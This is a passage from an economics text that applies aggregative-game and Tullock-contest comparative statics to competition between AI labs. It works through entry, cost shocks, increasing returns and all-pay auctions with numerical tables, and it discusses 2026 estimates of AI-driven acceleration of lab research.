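The theorem covers only extreme equilibria, and this restriction matters. *Comparative Statics for Market Games* (Corchón 1993) gives an example with three competitors, here called labs, in which one lab does less after its costs fall. Lab 1's cost per unit falls steeply as it grows, and its best reply is 12 minus twice its rivals' combined effort. Each rival cuts its effort by only half a unit for every unit the other two labs put in. In equilibrium, lab 1 puts in 4 units and each rival 2. A fall in lab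 1's costs then raises its best reply by 1 whatever the rivals do, yet in the new equilibrium lab 1 puts in 1 unit and each rival 3. Lab 1's profit falls from 4 to almost nothing, while each rival's rises from 4 to 9.

If the same formulas hold for all efforts from zero upwards, the game has two other equilibria, one in which lab 1 stays out and one in which only lab 1 takes part.

| Equilibrium | Lab 1, before → after | Rivals combined, before → after | Total, before → after |
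|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 stays out | 0 → 0 | 6.67 → 6.67 | 6.67 → 6.67 |
| All three are active | 4 → 1 | 4 → 6 | 8 → 7 |
| Lab 1 is alone | 12 → 13 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 13 |

Lab 1's smallest effort stays at 0 and its largest rises from 12 to 13, as Theorem 4 requires. The perverse result occurs only in the middle equilibrium, where the labs are unlikely to remain for long. If lab 1's effort drifts one unit above 4, its rivals cut theirs by a combined two thirds of a unit, which raises lab 1's best reply by one and a third units. Lab 1 then has reason to raise its effort further.

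Acemoglu and Jensen add a corollary about who gains and who loses from a shock. Suppose every lab is worse off when its rivals do more, and the shock itself benefits the lab that receives it. Then, in the extreme equilibria, that lab ends up at least as well off as before, and at least one rival ends up no better off. In the running example, free compute at lab 1 raises its profit from 16 to 36 and lowers lab 2's from 16 to 9.

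The corollary guarantees harm to only one rival because the theorem determines only how the rivals' combined effort changes. If their combined effort falls, at least one rival must have cut back, and a lab whose own payoffs have not changed cuts back only when it faces more effort from others. Another rival might face less effort, if its other competitors cut back by more than lab 1 added, and it would then gain from lab 1's favorable shock.

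### Why total effort can still fall

Whether a newcomer speeds up the whole field depends on total effort, including its own. By Theorem 3, the existing labs' combined effort falls or stays the same when the newcomer enters. The theorem does not determine whether the newcomer's effort is larger than any such fall.

Identical labs with straight-line replies show what decides it. If each of N labs puts in a minus b times its rivals' combined effort, and all do the same amount, total effort is

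Q = Na / (1 + (N − 1)b).

Total effort rises with N if b is below 1 and falls if b is above 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it rises from 1.33 to 1.5 when a third lab joins two. With a = 1 and b = 1.2, it falls from 0.909 to 0.882, because the two original labs each cut their effort from about 0.455 to 0.294, and their combined cut of about 0.32 is slightly more than the 0.294 the newcomer adds.

Corchón shows how such replies can arise in a market where the price falls linearly with total output. They are steeper than one for one when a firm's cost of producing one more unit falls faster with its own output than the price falls with total output.

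This fall in total effort occurs at the equal split, which the labs would probably not reach if each adjusted gradually, always moving part of the way towards its best reply. With b = 1.2, if one of two labs raises its effort by 0.01 from the equal split and the other lowers its effort by 0.01, the first lab's best reply rises by 0.012 and the second's falls by 0.012. The gap widens until one lab makes all the effort. That outcome is stable, with a total of 1, and it remains a stable equilibrium when a third lab arrives, because the newcomer's best reply to an effort of 1 is zero.

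*On the effects of entry* (Seade, 1980) gives a general result for *Cournot markets*, in which firms choose how much of the same good to sell. If the equilibrium is stable, entry raises industry output and lowers profit per firm. Output per firm can rise or fall, but if efforts are substitutes and all firms produce the same amount, it can only fall. *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets* (Amir and Lambson, 2000) also studies identical firms, but follows the smallest and largest equilibria instead of relying on stability. It finds that entry raises industry output if price falls faster than marginal cost, and can lower it if economies of scale are strong enough to make marginal cost fall faster than price.

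Stability is a weaker safeguard than Seade's result might suggest. In *A Non-Quasi-Competitive Cournot Oligopoly with Stability*, Villanova, Paradís and Viader construct a market where several firms produce less in total than a monopolist would, and so charge a higher price, even though each equilibrium is unique and stable under gradual adjustment. In *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*, Villanova, Paradís and colleagues construct one where the price rises with every new entrant.

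For example, suppose a lab on its own puts in 1 unit of effort. It cuts this by 1.5 units for each unit of rival effort up to 0.3, and by two thirds of a unit for each unit beyond that. Two such labs settle at 0.45 each, so the second lab's arrival lowers total effort from 1 to 0.9. This equilibrium is the only one, and it is stable because near 0.45 each lab cuts its effort by less than its rival adds. The steeper cuts happen only at levels of rival effort between those a lab faces alone and with one rival. Seade's result does not rule this out, because Seade treats the number of firms as if it could grow by fractions. With "one and a half" labs, rival effort would still be below 0.3, where the cuts are steep enough to make the equilibrium unstable.

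Such replies are also compatible with profit maximisation. Corchón proves that any continuous and strictly decreasing best replies can come from firms facing linear demand, given suitable costs, so assuming strategic substitutes restricts behaviour very little.

Differences between labs create further exceptions. Suppose lab 1 cuts its effort by 0.5 units for each unit its rivals add, lab 2 cuts its effort by 1.2, and both start at 4 units. In the table, a "push" raises a lab's best reply by the stated amount whatever its rivals do, and the newcomer supplies 1 unit whatever the other labs do. The equilibria are all unique and stable.

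| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Newcomer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | – | 8 |
| A newcomer supplies 1 unit | 4.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 7.75 |
| Lab 1 gets a push of 1 | 6.5 | 1 | – | 7.5 |
| Lab 1 gets a push of 1 and lab 2 a push of 0.1 | 6.375 | 1.25 | – | 7.625 |
| Both labs get a push of 1 | 5.25 | 3.5 | – | 8.75 |

Every row agrees with the theorems. The newcomer reduces the existing labs' combined effort from 8 to 6.75, and a push to lab 1 alone raises lab 1's effort and lowers lab 2's. Yet total effort falls in three of the four cases. Lab 1 even increases its effort when the newcomer arrives, because lab 2 cuts back and leaves lab 1 facing less competition than before.

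The last two rows concern shocks that favour several labs at once, such as cheaper chips or a general subsidy. The substitutes theorems give no general direction for these. In this example, the total rises if the two pushes are equal and falls if lab 1's is much larger. Theorem 2 does cover one such shock, a market expansion in which customers want a fixed amount more at every price. This affects the labs in the same way as a withdrawal of outside effort, so the smallest and largest equilibrium totals rise or stay the same.

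### Corchón's stronger conditions

Corchón's earlier paper, published in 1994 as *Comparative statics for aggregative games. The strong concavity case*, obtains the direction in which total effort changes by assuming more. It treats a lab's marginal payoff, the gain from one more unit of its own effort, as a function of the lab's effort and total effort. It assumes that this marginal payoff falls strictly when either of these rises and the other stays the same. With straight-line replies, this means that b lies strictly between 0 and 1.

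Entry raises total effort, which can be proved by contradiction. In equilibrium, every active lab's marginal payoff is zero. Suppose a newcomer became active and the total fell or stayed the same. Each existing lab would then have to do at least as much as before to keep its marginal payoff at zero. But with the newcomer's effort added, the total would be higher than before, which contradicts the assumption. So the total must rise, and each existing lab must do less to keep its marginal payoff at zero.

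The same reasoning applies to shocks. If one lab receives a positive shock, the total rises, so every other active lab does less. The total therefore rises by less than the favoured lab's own effort does, whereas with complements it rises by more. The table compares these results with those that require only substitutes. Statements about profits assume that labs are worse off when their rivals do more, and that a shock benefits the lab that receives it.

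| Change | Substitutes only | Corchón's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A new lab becomes active | Existing labs' combined effort falls; total open | Every existing lab does less and earns less; total rises |
| One lab receives a positive shock | Its effort rises and rivals' combined effort falls; it gains and at least one rival loses; total open | The same, but every rival does less and earns less; total rises |
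| All labs receive a positive shock | Open, except where Theorem 2 applies | Total rises; individual labs' efforts and profits open |

The entries under "substitutes only" hold for the smallest and largest equilibria, and include the possibility of no change. Under Corchón's conditions, there is only one equilibrium.

Even these conditions do not determine how each lab responds when everyone's costs fall. Corchón gives an example in which the most efficient firm shrinks. The same can happen in the running example, where the price is 15 − Q. Suppose lab 1's cost is 2 per unit and lab 2's is 7, so that they put in 6 units and 1 unit. If a new generation of chips halves both costs, total effort rises from 7 to 8.5, with lab 2 expanding to 3 units and lab 1 cutting back to 5.5. Lab 1 does less and earns less because its cost falls by only 1 per unit, while lab 2's falls by 3.5.

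The Tullock contest satisfies one part of Corchón's assumption, that a lab's marginal payoff falls as its own effort rises with total effort held fixed. The assumption also requires the marginal payoff to fall when the total rises and the lab's own effort stays the same, but in the contest this happens only if the lab supplies less than half of the total. Acemoglu and Jensen therefore drop the requirement of substitutes for contests and rely on local solvability instead.

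## When total effort rises: local solvability and the Tullock contest

A Tullock contest has neither strategic substitutes nor strategic complements, so the theorems for those two kinds of game do not apply. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs 1. If a lab's rivals put in 0.04 units in total, its best reply is 0.16. If they put in 0.25, its best reply rises to 0.25, and if they put in 0.64, it falls back to 0.16. A lab with weak rivals can win with little effort, and a lab with very strong rivals has little to gain from trying, so a lab works hardest when its rivals' effort is in between.

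The second half of *Aggregate Comparative Statics* uses local solvability, a condition on backward replies, to analyze games like this. Acemoglu and Jensen must assume smoother payoffs here than for games with strategic substitutes, but they can then determine whether total effort rises or falls.

### The marginal payoff at a fixed total

In an aggregative game, a lab's marginal payoff depends only on its own effort sᵢ and the aggregate Q. Acemoglu and Jensen write it as Ψᵢ(sᵢ, Q). At a best reply the lab gains nothing from a small change in effort, so its backward replies to a total Q are the efforts that solve

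Ψᵢ(sᵢ, Q) = 0.

In the simple Tullock contest, where a lab pays c for each unit of effort x and the prize is worth V, the marginal payoff is

V(Q − x)/Q² − c.

*Local solvability* requires that wherever Ψᵢ is zero, its derivative with respect to the lab's own effort, with Q held fixed, is not zero. *Uniform local solvability* requires this derivative to be negative at those points. Under the uniform condition, if a lab that was content with its effort added a unit while its rivals removed one, keeping the total the same, it would then want to do less. The simple contest always satisfies this condition because the derivative is −V/Q².

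The uniform condition guarantees that each total has at most one backward reply, because with Q fixed, Ψᵢ can cross zero only from above as the lab's effort rises. Two such crossings would require a crossing from below between them. The backward reply also changes continuously with the total.

The difference between the two versions of local solvability matters when labs can drop out. For the earlier example of labs whose best reply is 1 minus 1.2 times their rivals' effort, the marginal payoff can be written as 1 − 1.2Q + 0.2s, which rises with own effort s when total effort Q is fixed. This satisfies the plain version but not the uniform one, and adding a third such lab to two lowers the smallest equilibrium total. The plain version rules out this case only if we also assume that a lab choosing zero effort has a marginal payoff of exactly zero there. A lab that stays out because it would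 lose money by taking part violates that assumption. The uniform version doesn't need the assumption when effort is a single number, so it is more useful for races that labs may leave.

Neither version depends on the units used to measure effort. For example, an analyst who switches from compute to the logarithm of compute gets the same answer.

### Theorems 5 to 8

These theorems apply to games that Acemoglu and Jensen call nice. Payoffs must be twice differentiable, and any local maximum of a lab's payoff in its own effort must also be a global maximum, which concavity ensures. Theorem 5 shows that every nice game has an equilibrium, and that there is a smallest and a largest equilibrium total effort.

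Theorem 6 adds the assumption of local solvability. A positive shock to one or more labs, or to all of them, as when chips get cheaper, then raises the smallest and largest equilibrium levels of total effort or leaves them unchanged.

The proof again involves finding totals that equal the sum of the labs' backward replies. Each reply is continuous, so the sum is a continuous curve. It starts at or above the total and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal somewhere. A positive shock raises the marginal payoff of the labs it reaches. With the total held fixed, each of those labs must increase its effort to bring its marginal payoff back to zero. This shifts the whole curve up and moves the first and last points where it equals the total to higher totals.

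By Theorem 7, the smallest and largest totals never fall when a lab enters, and they rise if the newcomer makes any effort. The newcomer adds its own backward reply to the sum, which also shifts the curve up. These totals include the newcomer's effort, whereas the theorem on entry for games of substitutes covers only the existing labs.

Once we know whether total effort Q rises or falls, we can use Theorem 8 to study each lab's response, treating Q as given. When a shock that does not directly affect a lab raises the total, that lab increases its effort if a higher total raises its marginal payoff and reduces its effort if a higher total lowers it. A lab that receives the shock has an additional reason to increase its effort. If a higher total lowers its marginal payoff, the two effects conflict, and the theorem does not determine whether its effort rises or falls. The theorem covers only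 small changes, and only equilibria in which every lab is active and below its maximum effort.

Both halves of the theory can apply to the same game. Suppose again that labs contribute to a common pool of safety research. If a lab that became richer would spend part of the extra money on other things, contributions are strategic substitutes, so a new contributor lowers the combined contributions of the existing labs. If the richer lab would also want a larger pool, and payoffs are well behaved, uniform local solvability holds and the pool grows, which means the existing labs cut back by less than the newcomer gives.

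### A general contest

Acemoglu and Jensen apply their theorems to contests in which lab i's payoff is

Vᵢ × hᵢ(sᵢ)/(R + Q) − cᵢ(sᵢ), where Q = h₁(s₁) + … + hₙ(sₙ).

The *success function* hᵢ converts effort into impact on the contest, and cᵢ is the cost of effort. The fraction is the lab's chance of winning. The chance that nobody wins is R/(R + Q), so somebody always wins if R is zero. A positive R suits a race towards a goal that may be unreachable. Labs may differ in how much they value the prize, how effective their effort is and what it costs them. Acemoglu and Jensen point out that the most general earlier results required identical contestants.

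The fraction can also stand for a share of a divisible prize, such as revenue from AI services. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a contest of this type to divide profits in its leading example. But its firms all advance at the same speed and choose only when to stop, so theorems about the level of effort do not carry over directly. The payoff above does not describe Gan's model either, because the odds there depend on differences between the labs' arrival dates, and each lab also weighs the risk of catastrophe.

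The form of the fraction implies that when one contestant leaves, the others' chances keep the same proportions to one another. This is the most debatable of the five properties from which Stergios Skaperdas derives the fraction for contestants treated alike, a result that Corchón sets out in *The theory of contests*. Corchón gives a counterexample from a sports league with three teams. One team wins the league half the time when all three play, but would win every time if the third team stayed away, because that team sometimes takes points from it. An AI developer whose products compete mainly with those of one other lab would break the rule in a similar way. If labs fall into groups, such as countries, the method in Dickson's *Multiple-aggregate games* (2017) gives each group its own total. It first finds each group's combined reply to the other groups' totals, and then finds totals that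 are consistent with one another.

### The curvature condition

To apply Theorems 6 to 8, one has to check uniform local solvability. The marginal payoff in the general contest is

Ψᵢ = Vᵢhᵢ′ × (R + Q − hᵢ)/(R + Q)² − cᵢ′.

Its derivative with respect to sᵢ, with Q fixed, is

Vᵢhᵢ″ × (R + Q − hᵢ)/(R + Q)² − cᵢ″ − Vᵢ(hᵢ′)²/(R + Q)².

Only points where Ψᵢ = 0 matter. There, Vᵢ(R + Q − hᵢ)/(R + Q)² equals cᵢ′/hᵢ′, and substituting this into the derivative gives

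cᵢ′ × (hᵢ″/hᵢ′ − cᵢ″/cᵢ′) − Vᵢ(hᵢ′)²/(R + Q)².

The last term is always negative. The whole expression is therefore negative if

hᵢ″/hᵢ′ ≤ cᵢ″/cᵢ′.

In words, the cost function must curve upwards at least as much as the success function. Equivalently, each further unit of impact must cost the lab at least as much as the one before. The condition holds whenever effort has constant or diminishing returns and its cost rises in proportion or faster.

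If impact is s to the power r and cost is proportional to s to the power m, the condition becomes r ≤ m. It can therefore hold under increasing returns if costs rise steeply enough. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. If a lab's impact is proportional to its pace and compute has a constant price, then r is 1/2 and m is 1, so the condition holds. At a constant price, it would fail if r were above 1.

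Under the curvature condition, entry or any positive shock raises total effort in equilibrium, and each lab's response depends on its chance of winning (Acemoglu and Jensen, Proposition 3).

### When nobody makes an effort

The theorems assume that payoffs are smooth, but the original Tullock contest has R = 0, which makes payoffs jump where total effort is zero. If no lab makes any effort, the usual convention gives each an equal chance of winning, but a lab that then made the slightest effort would win for certain.

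Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, shows that the jump doesn't matter because no equilibrium lies near it. As the total approaches zero, the share of it that each lab would want to supply approaches one. For example, when the prize and the cost per unit are both 1 and the total is 0.01, each lab would want to supply 99 percent. With two or more labs, the backward replies add up to more than the total, so totals this small cannot be equilibria. Very large totals cannot be equilibria either, because the replies add up to less than the total. Every equilibrium must therefore lie between two positive totals, and in that range payoffs are smooth and the theorems apply.

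Jensen also proves that the contest has exactly one equilibrium under the curvature condition. If R = 0 and a lab supplies a share σ of the total, its marginal payoff is zero when

V(1 − σ)/Q = the cost of one more unit of impact.

If the total rose and the lab's share did not fall, the left-hand side of the equation would fall. The right-hand side would stay the same or rise, because the lab would produce more impact and marginal cost does not decrease with impact. The equation would no longer hold, so each active lab's share must fall as the total rises. The shares can therefore add up to one at only one total. Jensen extends the result to positive R, provided that every lab would make some effort if nobody else did.

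*Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies* (Gama and Rietzke, 2019) also derives comparative statics for contests of this family. Its techniques rely on ordering the players' actions, as the theory of complements does.

### The simple contest solved

If impact equals effort, R is zero and costs are proportional to effort, the equilibrium has an explicit formula. Let

kᵢ = cᵢ/Vᵢ,

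the cost of a unit of effort relative to the value of the prize. Setting the marginal payoff Vᵢ(Q − xᵢ)/Q² − cᵢ to zero and rearranging gives the lab's share of total effort, which is also its chance of winning:

xᵢ/Q = 1 − kᵢQ.

The shares of the n active labs must add up to one, so n − QΣk = 1, and

Q = (n − 1)/Σk,

where the sum runs over the active labs. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, use this share function to show that the equilibrium is unique. The table gives the results for several sets of labs.

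| Values of k | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | – | 0.667 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.16 | – | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.49 | 0.265 | 0.113 | – | 0.870 |

The first three rows show entry by identical labs. Total effort rises with each new lab, while each lab's effort falls. The increases get smaller because the existing labs' cuts offset a quarter of the third lab's effort but more than half of the fourth's. However many labs join, total effort stays below 1, the level where the labs' combined costs would equal the value of the prize.

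Diminishing returns change the amounts but not the pattern. Corchón gives the formula for identical labs whose impact is effort to the power ε, where ε is at most 1. Each lab's effort is ε times its effort in the simple contest, so with ε = 1/2 all the efforts in the first three rows halve.

In the fourth row, lab 1's cost relative to the prize falls from 1 to 0.5. Lab 1 more than doubles its effort, from 0.222 when the three labs are equal to 0.48, and its chance of winning rises from 33 to 60 percent. Each rival cuts its effort from 0.222 to 0.16, but total effort still rises from 0.667 to 0.80.

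In the last row, lab 2's relative cost has fallen as well, from 1 to 0.8. Total effort rises again, to 0.870, but this time the other two labs move in opposite directions. Lab 3 cuts its effort from 0.16 to 0.113, while lab 1 raises its effort slightly, from 0.48 to 0.49. Lab 1 is what Jensen calls an *absolute favourite*, a contestant at least as likely to win as all other outcomes combined, and such a contestant responds to a stronger rival by raising its effort. Lab 1's chance of winning still falls from 60 to 57 percent. If all three labs had started out equal, the same improvement at lab 2 would have made lab 1 cut its effort, from 0.222 to 0.204.

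*Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Matros, 2006) finds the same pattern when contestants value the prize differently. An additional player raises total spending relative to the prize and lowers the others' chances of winning, but an individual player may spend more or less than before.

### Which labs stay in

A lab's share, 1 − kᵢQ, reaches zero when kᵢQ equals 1, so a lab stays out if

kᵢQ ≥ 1.

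One can find the active labs by ranking all the labs from lowest k to highest and adding them one at a time, stopping at the first lab for which k times the total effort of the labs already added is at least 1. Suppose lab 1's k falls further to 0.4 and lab 2's to 0.5, while lab 3's remains 1. Labs 1 and 2 alone produce a total of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Lab 3's k times this total is more than 1, so lab 3 drops out.

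Total effort has then risen from 0.870 to 1.11, even though one fewer lab is taking part. Whether a lab's exit slows the race therefore depends on why it leaves. If a regulator simply barred lab 3 from the contest in the last row of the table, total effort would fall from 0.870 to 0.769. Lab 1 would reduce its effort from 0.49 to 0.47, and lab 2 would raise its effort from 0.265 to 0.296.

When R is zero, at least two labs always remain active, as *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) also notes for a general Tullock contest. A lab on its own would have no reason to make more than a token effort, so a rival could enter with little effort.

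The more leaders there are, the smaller the cost disadvantage a lab can have and still take part. Cornes and Hartley show that enough equally efficient contestants will drive out all less efficient ones. If the prize is worth the same to everyone and there are n equal leaders, another lab takes part only if its cost per unit is less than n/(n − 1) times theirs. This limit is twice the leaders' cost when there are two of them, 1.5 times when there are three, and 1.25 times when there are five.

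Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a related conclusion with a different contest model. They find that only the most competitive teams take part, and infer from the difficulty of building such a system that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large. In the simple Tullock contest, difficulty alone does not limit the number of labs. Any number of equally efficient labs will take part, because each can make a very small effort at a very small cost. A fixed cost of taking part would limit the number. Each of n equal labs earns V/n² before paying that cost, so if it is 5 percent of the prize V, at most four labs can break even.

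### Effort, impact and money

The theorems give the direction of change in Q, the sum of the labs' impacts hᵢ(sᵢ), but raw effort or spending can move the other way. Lab 1's k might fall from 1 to 0.5, as in the fourth row of the table, for at least three reasons. All of them raise Q from 0.667 to 0.80, but they affect compute and spending differently. In each case, a unit of compute initially costs 1, and the prize is worth 1 to the labs whose valuation has not changed.

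| Reason for the fall in k | Total impact (Q) | Total compute | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal labs, before the change | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The prize is worth twice as much to lab 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lab 1 pays half as much for compute | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Lab 1 gets twice the impact from each unit of compute | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

In the last case, lab 1 has found a better algorithm. It uses 0.24 units of compute, slightly more than the original 0.222, but they now have the effect of 0.48 units. Its rivals cut back by more than lab 1 adds, so the industry's compute and spending both fall, while total effective compute, the measure that determines who wins, rises. Someone who tracked only data-centre budgets would wrongly conclude that the race had slowed.

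Cornes and Hartley prove that in contests like this one, m active labs competing for a prize worth the same to each spend at most (m − 1)/m of that value in total, and they reach this limit only if their costs and effectiveness are identical. For three labs, the limit is 0.667 of the prize's value.

A change that affects all labs in the same proportion is simpler. If the price of compute halves for every lab, every k halves and each lab doubles its effort. Total effort therefore doubles, while total spending and each lab's chance of winning stay the same. If instead the prize doubles in value for every lab, effort and spending both double. Halving everyone's costs made the more efficient lab shrink in the earlier example of two labs selling to the same customers, but that cannot happen here.

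### The one-half threshold

The best reply in the simple contest shows why a one-half chance of winning separates the labs that respond to a higher total by doing more from those that do less. Let y be R plus the combined effort of a lab's rivals. The lab's payoff is Vx/(x + y) − cx, and its marginal payoff is zero when Vy/(x + y)² = c. Solving for x gives the best reply:

x = √(Vy/c) − y,

or zero if this is negative. With V and c both equal to 1, this yields the figures at the start of the section: 0.16 against 0.04, 0.25 against 0.25, and 0.16 against 0.64.

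The slope of the best reply is

½√(V/(cy)) − 1.

The first term is always positive, so the slope is greater than −1 and a lab never cuts its effort by as much as its rivals add. Selten's result then implies that each total has at most one backward reply, which also follows from uniform local solvability.

The slope of the lab's best reply is zero when y = V/(4c). The lab's own effort is then also V/(4c), so it has a one-half chance of winning. If y is smaller, the lab's best reply exceeds y, so its chance is above one half, and it responds to more rival effort by raising its own. It lowers its effort instead when y is larger and its chance is below one half. Because the best reply peaks at V/(4c), no lab ever spends more than a quarter of what the prize is worth to it.

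The same threshold applies to unequal labs with any success and cost functions that satisfy the curvature condition. The derivative of Ψᵢ with respect to Q has the same sign as

2hᵢ − (R + Q),

which is positive when the lab's chance of winning, hᵢ/(R + Q), is above one half. By Theorem 8, an absolute favourite therefore does more when entry or a shock elsewhere raises the total, or at least does no less, and every other lab that the shock does not touch does less.

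In a Tullock contest, a lab speeds up in response to its rivals only if it has a better than even chance of winning. At most one lab can be in that position at a time, and there may be none. The contest therefore does not fit the popular picture of a race in which every developer pushes harder because the others do, even though total effort rises whenever a new lab becomes active.

A large enough R removes the rising part of the best reply altogether. Since y is at least R, a lab's efforts are substitutes for its rivals' at every level if

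R ≥ V/(4c).

If this condition holds for every lab, using each lab's own V and c, the contest is a game of strategic substitutes, and the theorems for those games also apply. The condition also implies a substantial chance that the race has no winner. When R = 0.25 and V and c are both 1, that chance is 50 percent with one lab and 37 percent with two, and it falls towards 25 percent as more labs join.

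A fall in R can lower total effort, although both *Aggregate Comparative Statics* and Jensen's paper give it as an example of a positive shock, which should raise the total. In each lab's payoff, R works like the effort of an additional rival, and an absolute favourite does less when a rival's effort shrinks. Suppose that the prize is worth 1 and that effort costs lab 1 0.1 per unit and lab 2 1 per unit. When R is 0.4, lab 1 puts in 1.6 units and lab 2 stays out. When R falls to 0.1, lab 1 cuts its effort to 0.9 and lab 2 still stays out. In the simple contest with at least two active labs, the total rises when R falls. But if R represents how hard the goal is to reach, an easier goal can slow down a race that a single lab dominates.

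## Where the signs fail: increasing returns and winner-take-all races

The curvature condition ensures that total effort in a Tullock contest rises when a new lab becomes active or an existing one receives a positive shock. A lab whose research becomes more productive as it grows may violate this condition. Cheaper compute at one lab can then lower total effort.

### Increasing returns

Suppose impact is effort raised to the power r, each unit of effort costs 1 and the prize is worth 1. The condition fails whenever r is above 1, because each further unit of impact takes less effort than the one before. With r = 1.4, a lab that doubles its effort multiplies its impact by about 2.6.

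If N labs all make the same effort s, each lab's marginal payoff is zero when

s = r(N − 1)/N².

Each lab wins with probability 1/N, so its profit is 1/N − s. A lab can always get zero by staying out, so this profit must not be negative, which requires

r ≤ N/(N − 1).

The limit is 2 for two labs, 1.5 for three and about 1.33 for four. The table shows the formula's results for r = 1.4.

| Labs taking part | Effort of each | Total effort | Profit of each |
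|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0.933 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.2625 | 1.05 | −0.0125 |

Four equal labs would together spend more than the prize is worth, so each would do better to drop out. The symmetric equilibrium therefore disappears when a fourth lab enters, so the effect of entry on total effort in that equilibrium is undefined.

Other equilibria remain. With increasing returns, a small effort wins almost nothing, so a lab's profit first falls as its effort grows, then rises to a peak. The lab races only if its profit at the peak is at least what it would get by staying out. At the peak, a lab that wins with probability p spends r × p × (1 − p), so it breaks even only if p is at least 1 − 1/r. For r = 1.4 this is 29 percent, and at most three labs can each have that chance of winning. If there are four labs, three can race as before while the fourth stays out.

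But two labs racing at 0.35 each while the rest stay out is also an equilibrium, because a third would lose at least 0.012 by joining them. With three or more labs, total effort can therefore be either 0.70 or 0.933, depending on which others each lab expects to race.

A positive shock can also lower total effort and total impact, the quantity in the theorems. Suppose three equal labs are racing and lab 1's cost per unit falls by 15 percent. If all three stayed in, each rival's chance of winning would drop below 29 percent, so one of them leaves. Lab 1's effort is then 0.406 and the remaining rival's is 0.346. Total effort falls from 0.933 to 0.752, and total impact falls from 0.585 to 0.509. The three-lab equilibrium no longer exists after the shock, so this is not a switch between two equilibria that existed both before and after it.

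Even a race between two labs can have no equilibrium in definite efforts if their costs differ enough. If r is 1.4 and one lab's cost is more than about 1.9 times the other's, the weaker lab would win less than 29 percent of the time, so it quits. The stronger lab then needs very little effort to win, which gives the weaker one a reason to return. But *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) proves that a two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium if players can choose their efforts at random.

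Much less is known about larger groups of unequal labs. According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), equilibria are hard to compute when r is between 1 and 2. The break-even condition suggests why. If r is above 2, each active lab would need a better than even chance of winning, so two labs cannot both be active with definite efforts. If r is at most 1, the curvature condition guarantees a single equilibrium. Between these values, one has to work out which combinations of labs could all break even.

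### How rising costs restore the condition

Suppose impact is still s to the power 1.4, but cost is also s to the power 1.4. A lab's impact then equals its spending, which makes this the simple Tullock contest in different units. Four equal labs now each earn a profit of 0.0625 instead of making a loss, and a fifth lab would raise total impact from 0.75 to 0.80.

Jensen gives an example with even stronger increasing returns, in which impact grows exponentially with effort s, as e^(ks). The condition holds if cost grows as e^(ls) and l is at least k. In this contest, the odds between two labs depend on the difference between their efforts rather than the ratio, so a fixed lead gives the same odds at high effort as at low effort.

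A lab's costs could rise in this way if chips, electricity and experienced researchers become more expensive the more of them it tries to acquire at once. To tell whether the theorems apply, one therefore needs to know how fast the prices of research inputs rise with the amount a lab buys, as well as the returns to research.

### Do AI labs face increasing returns?

They might, because a lab's effort improves the systems that help do its research. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration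 to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR observed no strong diminishing returns, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Faster progress alone does not show that the success function is convex. That function describes how much more impact a lab would have at a given moment if it made more effort, whereas METR compared the same lab at different times. Suppose impact is A times the square root of effort, and better tools double A within a year. The same effort then produces twice as much progress, but returns to effort diminish as before. If A doubles at every lab, each lab's chance of winning also stays the same.

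Effort has also grown. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half if one counts the extra research compute that Anthropic had reason to add as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles progress, so returns are constant. They would be increasing if a lab that doubled its effort also made each unit of labour more productive. For example, if effective labour quadrupled while compute doubled, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. Cotra (2026) points out an opposing effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*: each improvement takes more work to find than the last, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner.

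### When the highest effort wins for certain

The larger r is, the more a small lead in effort raises a lab's chance of winning. In the limit, the lab with the highest effort is certain to win, however small its lead, and the others get nothing for their effort. Economists call this an *all-pay auction*. It approximates a research race in which the first lab to reach a goal takes everything and effort almost entirely determines who is first, though every research race involves some luck.

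The auction has no equilibrium in which each lab chooses a definite effort. If two labs value the prize at 1 and one puts in 0.5, the other can win by putting in slightly more. Each has reason to outbid the other until their efforts reach 1, when one of them does better to quit. The other would then cut its effort to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to return. In equilibrium, the labs must therefore be unpredictable. Economists model this by letting them choose their efforts at random, and call such an equilibrium *mixed*.

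*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes all the equilibria of the auction. As in the simple Tullock contest, a lab with a third of its rivals' cost per unit of effort behaves like one that values the prize three times as much as they do.

Suppose three labs value the prize at 3, 1 and 0.9. There is then only one equilibrium, a result that Baye and colleagues credit to Arye Hillman and John Riley:

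- Lab 1 picks an effort between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
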